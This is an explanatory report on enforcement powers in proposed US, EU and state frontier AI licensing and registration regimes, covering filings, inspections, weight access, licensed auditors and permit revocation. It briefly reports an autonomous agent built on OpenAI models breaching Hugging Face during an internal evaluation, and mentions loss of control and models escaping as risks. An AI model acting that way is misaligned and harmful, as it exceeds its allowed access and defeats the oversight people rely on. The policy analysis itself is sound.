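# Enforcement powers proposed for frontier AI licensing and registration regimes

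## What licensing and registration regimes are, and what enforcement has to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computation used to train them, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model, and the regulator can refuse or revoke that permission. Under a registration regime, the developer must identify itself and file information but doesn't need approval. Both regimes depend on enforcement, meaning the powers a regulator has over a company that breaks the rules, hides information or continues after being ordered to stop.

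Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks have long needed government permission to operate, but frontier AI developers mostly do not. As of early December 2026, no American or European AI statute requires a developer to obtain a license before training or releasing a model. Several proposals would, and others would let a government block a model without requiring a license.

### From chips to downloadable weights

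A regulator has to tie permission to an event it can identify, so the stages of a model's life matter. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) names hardware, training and deployment as the three stages. A developer first assembles thousands of specialized AI chips in a data center, or rents them from a compute provider, typically a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Then it trains the model, which starts as a structure of random numbers. Software processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the numbers until they encode the ability to write programs or solve math problems. The adjusted numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

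Training can take several months. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, points out that the line between training and deployment is blurred in practice. The developer's staff and paid testers use a model before its public release. Developers keep some models to themselves and sell the intellectual property those models produce.

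Developers usually release a model through a website, an app or a connection to other companies' software. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Anyone can then download and modify them, and an order to the developer will not retrieve the copies. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

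A government could require a license for the data center, the training run, internal use, public release or the publication of weights. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would apply for one license to train a model in them and another to offer it to customers. A single license with continuing conditions could replace these separate licenses. So could a release license that the regulator grants only if the earlier training was safe and secure, although that condition would come too late to help if someone had already stolen the weights.

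The stage at which a law applies determines which events it covers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might well not cover a repeat of the same breach.

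### Registering, and three things to license

Registration is the lightest of these arrangements. The disclosure programs in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business with a state agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state learns who the developers are and how to reach them, but does not decide what they may build.

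Licensing a developer means approving the company itself rather than its individual products. Under European banking law, for example, a bank needs authorization to operate, and its supervisor can revoke that authorization. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would license auditors instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would license private "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one of these organizations but would not need a license themselves.

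A license can also cover one training run. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would require a training license before any run above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation). The applicant would have to present a plan for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. The other two tiers are a compute license for large data centers and an application license for companies that build products on an approved model.

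A release license does not restrict training but requires approval before the public gets access, as drug law does. The closest proposal in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938. It forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without joining an Energy Department testing program and providing what the department requests, which can include code, training data and weights. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer whose model did badly in the tests could still deploy it. The ban also does not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. However, the duty to join the program starts once a company takes steps toward a training run.

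### The case for asking first

The current debate over licensing frontier models began with Anderljung and colleagues in 2023. Their argument rests on three features of the technology: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed; developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used; and capabilities spread quickly through theft, leaks, publication or imitation. A regulator who waits for harm before acting may therefore be too late to control the dangerous model.

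Anderljung and colleagues describe ways to secure compliance, from least to most severe. The first is voluntary standards and certification, which they judge insufficient for frontier models. The second is a supervisory authority that can demand information, publicize violations, impose fines and, in bad cases, shut a company out of the market. Its weakness is that it penalizes a company only after a breach. The third is licensing, which requires a developer to show that it meets the safety standards before it goes ahead, and to keep meeting them to keep the license.

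The proposed regimes would mainly license wide deployment, and might also license development. The argument for licensing development is that someone could steal a model before its release, and that internal use can also have large effects. Existing law offers a few precedents. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

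Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate, a limit that later summaries tend to omit. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted investment in standards and testing methods first, because a regulator needs an agreed way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one before it can sensibly refuse a license. Smith, who wrote six months later and was more favorable to licensing, still called the science of AI evaluation immature.

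The main dispute is whether frontier models now meet that condition. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research as areas where severe harm is plausible in the near term, and says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments. But it does not propose a general license. Under the main option it describes, an agency reviews test results and outside evaluations, then seeks remedies for specific failings. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, does not let the evaluator block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this difference between the two plans as central.

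### Entrenchment and capture

The main objection to licensing is that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a security program or safety assessment costs a ten-person company nearly as much as it costs a large one, which can spread the expense over far more revenue. Smith warns that excessive or overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. The regulator could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies hold most of the expertise in frontier AI, so an understaffed agency will depend on them to explain what is risky, which tests are fair and what standards are reasonable. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, concede both dangers and add that badly designed rules could slow safety research.

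Supporters answer that the rules can be confined to a few companies. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill that is not a licensing bill, make this case for it. Representative Scott Franklin said it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that pass a compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

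This answers the worry about startups fairly well, but it does much less about regulatory capture and may make it worse. A regulator that supervises five companies will know their staff, rely on their data and perhaps depend on them for funding. ControlAI suggests funding its regulator through industry fees, and the Great American AI Act would let CAISI charge fees to large developers as well as auditors. Anderljung and colleagues recommend outside expertise, a wide range of interests in rulemaking, and waiting periods before officials take jobs with the companies they regulated. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the agency can hire people who understand the models.

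### The proposals and laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The table lists the texts that matter most for enforcement. The oldest is a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted a new federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest models.

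| Name | Date | Author | Status | Type of regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill (Responsible Advanced AI Act) | 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Advocacy proposal | Licensing |
| Three-tier licenses | Undated | ControlAI | Advocacy proposal | Licensing of training, compute and applications |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee; no further action by June 2026 | Compulsory testing before release |
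| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act | Transparency, with licensed auditors |
| Advanced AI Framework | June 2026 | Anthropic | Company proposal | Testing, with options for blocking models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and others | Introduced in House; under revision in late November 2026 | Transparency, audits and incident reporting |
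| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | Reps. Lieu and Moran | In House Homeland Security Committee, late November 2026 | Duty to keep a means of shutdown, with government orders |
| SB 53 | 2025 | California | Law | Transparency and incident reporting |
| RAISE Act | 2025 | New York | Law | Transparency, incident reporting and registration |
| SB 315 | 2026 | Illinois | Passed by legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 | Transparency, registration and audits |
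| EU AI Act | 2024 | European Union | Law | Notification and safety duties for the most powerful models |

Congress is still working on the federal bills. The FRONTIER Act turned the frontier-model part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantive obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would instead keep state laws that offer stronger protections, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends in January. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep.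 Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

### What enforcement has to do

Whatever form the regime takes, enforcement has to detect a breach, stop it, deter the next one and restrain the regulator.

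Detection comes first because the regulator cannot act on what it does not know about, and much of the relevant activity happens inside the company. The regulator can easily notice a public release, but it may miss an unlicensed training run in a rented data center or a test result that the developer leaves out of its report.

A fine alone doesn't stop a breach, since a company can pay it and keep the model running. The regulator needs a way to halt the training run or cut off access, and it needs to act before anyone publishes the weights. Deterrence depends on how other developers weigh the penalty against the gains from a breach. If months of early access to the market are worth more than the expected penalty, a rational company may accept the penalty as a business expense.

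The regulator's power needs limits because an agency that can block a model could also use that power to favor a competitor or punish a company for its politics. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to seek its remedies in court, act only on a fixed list of violations and hold equally capable models to the same standard. Such limits slow the regulator down, and Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality an AI regulator can have. If a developer wins a month's delay in court, it may finish its training run before the judge rules.

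## Inspecting developers and demanding information

To detect a breach, a regulator needs legal powers to obtain evidence from the developer. The mildest is the power to require the developer to file reports, and the most intrusive is the power to demand a copy of the model's weights. In between are powers to demand documents, interview staff, test the model, and enter offices and data centers.

### Required filings

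California's SB 53 relies mainly on filings. Large developers publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and they report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies then check their claims. In September, U.S. senators proposed a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

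Filings can expose a company that breaks its published promises or reports an incident late, but they reveal little if the company includes few details. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its safety practices only briefly and generally. The framework still satisfies the California law, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

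The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file that names its main owners and contacts. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years. The requirement resembles a license, except that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be in charge, would have no express power to reject a complete statement.

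The bill's reports on internal use matter more for detection. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or loss of control of a model. The earlier draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), allowed 15 days. A company could black out trade secrets in what it publishes but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.

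All of this depends on the company looking for problems and reporting them honestly. The FRONTIER Act bans knowingly inaccurate statements in the report that accompanies a new model. But a developer that never tested for a dangerous capability could fail to report it without knowingly stating anything inaccurate.

### Document demands and interviews

A document demand lets the regulator choose which records it sees. The regulator might request the raw test results behind a published summary, or the emails in which managers decided to release a model, and find that the company left out a bad result. A demand won't reveal anything that nobody wrote down, and officials need to know enough about AI development to request the right files.

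Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges them to keep, along with any other information needed to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt a request when it needs information for its own work. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect.

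American agencies usually demand information by subpoena. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Under the lenient test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must be specific enough, and the records must be relevant. The agency will normally win, but the dispute takes time. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power. The official could order extra assessments and obtain auditors' unredacted reports and supporting materials, but only for the very largest developers.

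Interviews can fill gaps in the records. An engineer may explain why a team skipped a test, or mention that a manager overruled an objection. The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors access to the developer's personnel, whereas Articles 91 and 92 of the EU Act provide for no compulsory interviews. Employees may volunteer very little in an interview, however, if they sit next to a company lawyer and expect to keep working for the company.

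### Testing the model

A regulator can check a developer's results by testing the model directly. Testers can try to make the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and see whether its safeguards prevent this.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it obtained under Article 91 do not settle whether the developer complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most powerful models, particularly after the scientific panel raises an alert. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers are strong, but they are mostly a second step after the Office has requested documents.

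American proposals focus on the weeks before release. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for companies to provide models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release. A September 2026 Senate bill for an AI Safety Board sets the period at 45 days. A longer window gives testers more time to discover what a model can do, but the developer loses sales.

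Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by training compute. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would cover a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. However, someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing duty applies to it.

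None of these powers to inspect developers and demand information is law. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organizations had urged Senate leaders to make independent evaluation mandatory. They argued in a letter that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

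Tests tied to release leave a large gap. The 21 days in S. 5061 are counted back from a model's introduction into interstate or foreign commerce, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers might never trigger the tests. The EU duties apply to models placed on the European market, which leaves a similar gap. Developers can also change a released model after testing ends. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment after a substantial modification.

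### Entry to premises and the warrant rule

Inspectors who enter a data center can see which chips are running, who has access to the servers that hold the model weights, and whether the security matches the company's description. If they can read the data center's job logs, they could also find a training run that the developer had not declared. Entry would also help officials confirm that a developer has obeyed a shutdown order. But inspectors have to know which building to visit, and the developer may rent chips in several countries.

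In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for such visits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. An agency can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the business under a reasonable general inspection plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

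The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where inspectors may enter without a warrant. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

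Frontier AI has little history of regulation, which makes it harder to claim the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. But *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, offers some support. The Court reasoned that an industry's regulatory history could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. The deciding factor was how pervasive and regular the regulation is. A full licensing regime with scheduled inspections might meet that standard, while a register with annual reports probably would not. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing a warrant procedure into the law, and inspections would lose little of their surprise.

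S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act give government officials no right to enter a developer's premises.

### Handing over weights and code

Testers who have a model's weights can work without the developer watching. They can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which shows what a thief could do with it, and they can study its internal workings.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, goes furthest in demanding information from developers. The Energy Department could request code, training data and weights, as well as the software that runs the model and detailed information about its architecture and training. The only limit is that the materials must be necessary for the testing program. The department could learn from training data that a developer used dangerous biological research it claimed to have excluded, or from code that a safeguard was never switched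 on. The program would run classified tests in which specialists attack the model at least as hard as real-world attackers would. Where feasible, it would also arrange blind evaluations and assessments by third parties.

Because the bill's duties start before training, the department could apparently demand a model that the company never plans to release. This closes much of the gap left by tests tied to release, though the department would still have to know that the model exists.

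S. 5061 would also require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the models' weights and details of how they run, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (*Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*).

The main objection to collecting model weights is that they could be stolen. If one agency held the weights from every leading developer, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all in a single break-in. The Energy Department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it is better prepared than most agencies. But S. 2938 sets no rules for how the department must store the weights, who may handle them, or when it must delete them.

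Testing on the developer's premises would avoid making another copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to annual audits, in which a developer may require auditors to review material on site and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. But the developer controls the machines and can see which tests the visitors run. A sealed room at the developer's site, where testers use the full weights on a computer with no network connection, would preserve most of the benefit. Because a copy could be stolen, demanding one seems hard to justify unless the developer has obstructed on-site testing.

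### Licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft give most of the inspection work to private firms. The draft uses one licensed auditor for everything, while the later FRONTIER Act splits the work into two parts.

| | Draft: licensed audit | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
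| Must the auditor hold a license? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law and adequacy of safety measures | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether safety measures are adequate |
| Frequency | Every six months | Every year | At least every six months |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the company qualifies if later | One year after the first available auditor gets a license, or 90 days after the company qualifies if later |

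Under the FRONTIER Act, safety measures are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make a comparable judgment about medicines, but under the Act a private firm licensed by the Under Secretary would make it first.

To obtain the license, a firm submits a plan that covers its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and how it will keep up with the technology. It must also name its subcontractors and describe its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.

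A licensed auditor would have timely access, on request, to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the auditor would have to describe any material restriction in its report. The assessment would cover internal use as well as public release, so outsiders would have regular contact with unreleased models, which few other proposals provide for.

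The auditor sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the auditor has seven more to judge whether that response is adequate. If the auditor concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must file a supplementary report within seven days. The auditor can also refer violations to the Attorney General.

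The grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's license include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. An auditor also loses its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safety measures. The draft listed no exception to this last ground, so an auditor could have lost its license because a developer ignored its warnings. The FRONTIER Act exempts an auditor from this ground if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rewards auditors for reporting problems, but it may also encourage them to pad their reports with recommendations to protect themselves.

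If only two or three firms hold licenses, compulsory revocation of one license could leave a major developer without an auditor. The Under Secretary may therefore hesitate to make the finding that triggers revocation.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

In both bills, and in Illinois's SB 315, the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois has enacted SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but it gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors who depend on AI companies for income compete to cause them the least trouble. Bullock thinks the law is well designed and attributes this risk to the state's limited capacity to run a technical auditing program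 for companies based elsewhere.

Bullock saw the draft's federal licensing as the remedy. The FRONTIER Act keeps licensing only for the top group of developers. For the annual audit of other large developers, it uses wording close to Illinois's and requires no license. It forbids financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

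A regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this combination on polluting industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. A control group of plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other plants had randomly assigned auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they visited cut their emissions.

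The result may not fully apply to AI. An inspector can remeasure smoke from a chimney, but there is no comparably settled measure of whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. Pooled funding seems easier to adopt, since developers could pay a levy from which the agency pays the auditors.

Neither bill requires random assignment or pooled payment. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report each year on whether the auditors remain independent. The act would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it leaves the threat of losing their license as the main deterrent to careless auditing.

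The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

It is also unclear whether developers must fix the problems an audit finds. Bullock pointed out that, under the draft, a developer might satisfy the law by hiring an auditor and opening its records, then do nothing about the findings. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to respond in writing and lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. But its penalty clause covers failures to cooperate and report, and does not expressly punish a failure to fix the problem.

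### Thin government expertise

Private auditors reduce the amount of testing a government has to do itself, but officials still need to be able to recognize a weak audit plan. The Institute for Security and Technology found that neither the evaluation methods nor the certified assessors exist yet, and expects both to take several years to develop. This delay is more serious under the FRONTIER Act because its licensed assessments start only after the first available auditor receives a license. If no firm qualifies, the largest developers never have to hire an auditor.

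To address the shortage, the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no comparable sum, and the fees it collects from large developers cover only the cost of the register.

Bullock argues that this is a reason to start early, because an agency cannot acquire expertise in the days after an emergency, and only the federal government has the resources to do the work. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department might not prioritize it, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's skepticism about AI safety. The EU can bring in knowledge more quickly by using its power to appoint outside experts, though some of them may have worked for the developers under review.

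### What whistleblowers add

Employees can reveal what inspections are least likely to find, such as a secret training run, a test result that managers hid, or a model that the regulator did not know about. They risk their jobs by doing so. CSIS found that most frontier AI frameworks protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul do not.

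The Great American AI Act draft would forbid companies to retaliate against employees or contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. Bullock thinks this adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers more valuable protection because it also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Much dangerous AI development is currently legal, so an engineer who believes that a model is close to escaping the company's control may have no violation to report.

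The FRONTIER Act drops the draft's whistleblower section, so it would give no federal protection to employees who report an incident. It does create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, but reviewing reports from the public is optional, even when they come from employees.

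## Refusing, suspending and revoking permission to train or release

When an inspection turns up a serious problem, the regulator needs a way to make the developer stop. Under a licensing regime, it can refuse, suspend or revoke a license, or attach conditions to one. Under the weaker regimes now before Congress, the government could at most block a particular release, and in some cases could only write a report about the model.

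### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI would require a training license for any run above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. In the British version of its plan, the applicant's safety measures would have to match the promises that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

Data centers and cloud companies would need a compute license if their machines can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A data center at that limit would take over three years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, and finishing in three months would take about 13 times as much capacity. The license therefore covers facilities much smaller than a frontier developer would normally use, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a run across several sites.

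The application license is for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for and which sectors will use it. This is meant to stop a developer from getting approval for one narrow use of a general-purpose model and then selling it for other uses. Approval would be automatic if a product closely resembled a licensed one and added no significant capabilities. Automatic approval would keep the regulator from being overwhelmed with applications, but it would also give companies a reason to describe every upgrade as insignificant.

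ControlAI would also forbid some kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A regulator that applied the second ban literally would have to refuse Anthropic a training license until it changed how it does research.

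### The Center for AI Policy's four permits

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) is a complete draft bill for Congress that would create a new agency to run the permit system. The blogger Zvi reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Initially, systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would count as low-concern and face no restrictions.

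Above that level, a medium-concern system needs registration but no permit. The developer files a training plan covering the purpose, location and maximum computation, then tests the model every month. If the model scores 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the model now counts as high-concern, a category that requires up to four permits.

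| Permit | What it covers | What the agency considers | What requires a new permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Customer checks, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft | A substantial change or addition to the hardware |
| Training | One AI system | Intended capabilities, predictions of how they will develop, compute budget, precautions against the model escaping | Features missing from the original permit |
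| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are | A different set of weights |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a particular set of users | Evidence of safe behavior, plans for monitoring and shutdown, catastrophic risks | A substantial change to the model or its users |

The agency would review the tier thresholds every year. Zvi points out that the bill requires the agency to correct thresholds that have become inadequate, but doesn't require it to relax those that have become unnecessary. Existing systems would be exempt, and developers of specialized tools such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Zvi objects that the fast track depends on a system's purpose rather than its capabilities, which determine how dangerous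 it is. An image generator, for instance, might have worrying abilities that its stated purpose doesn't reveal.

A year later the group published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page describes as a set of testing requirements.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*, which scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted in 2023, would use a government "negative list" of risky AI activities, rather than thresholds or tiers, to decide who needs a permit. Developers would need a permit for anything on the list and would only have to file information about other activities.

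### Deciding on an application

Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, three randomly selected officials would judge each application, with help from private technical experts. They would have 60 days, although the bill allows for the agency having too few staff to meet that deadline. The panel could approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or approve it with conditions. Possible conditions include outside audits, break-in attempts by hired hackers, limits on computation and compulsory insurance.

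A training permit is harder to judge than a deployment permit because the model does not exist yet. The panel can't test it, so it has to judge the developer's predictions. The bill calls for a theory of how the model's capabilities will develop and a plan in case the theory is wrong, which can include halting the run and telling the government. The permit then includes a condition for stopping, and the regulator only has to prove that the model has departed from the forecast, not that it is dangerous. I think this is the best idea in the bill, though a developer could defeat it by making its forecasts vague.

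The panel would also weigh the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Zvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, is uneasy about this. A developer could meet every written requirement and still be refused because officials distrust it, and an administration could use the same discretion to punish a company it dislikes or keep newcomers out. But if a regulator must approve everyone who meets the written requirements, those requirements have to be strict enough to control the least responsible applicant, which would burden everyone else. Zvi would turn more of the scored factors into fixed requirements, so that a company would at least know what it must do before it spends billions of dollars on chips.

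Another problem with random panels is that a rejected developer could revise its application slightly and try again, hoping for friendlier officials. It could also appeal. Zvi argues that this structure suits criminal trials, where the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person, but not licensing, where the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous model. Sending a resubmitted application back to the panel that rejected it would reduce the incentive to keep trying.

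The agency would have 12 months to define the most dangerous tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to write the tier's deployment requirements. The bill suggests that, in writing them, the agency consider whether the developer can prove mathematically that the system is safe and whether the system is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction. Zvi thinks no current system could meet such a standard, so the tier would amount to a ban until the science improves.

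### From a breach to reinstatement

ControlAI's brief gives no procedure for suspending, revoking or renewing a license. New York State Assembly bill A. 3356, which would license AI much more broadly, would give New York's Department of State discretion to refuse a license. The department could also suspend, cancel or revoke a license after giving notice and an opportunity to be heard, or immediately if the public needed protection. An earlier New York bill, *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023), would have required both registration and licensing for high-risk systems.

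Some of these steps would already apply to a federal license. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before suspending or revoking the license. The agency can skip both if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

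Suppose a developer has a permit for a three-month training run, and a monthly test shows that the unfinished model is far better at finding software vulnerabilities than the developer predicted. The regulator sends a notice and allows 30 days for a response. If training continues, a third of the run will pass before the regulator decides anything, and the model may become more dangerous every week. Suspending training while the developer responds would be safer. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so the main losses from a suspension, idle chips and lost time, are large but reversible.

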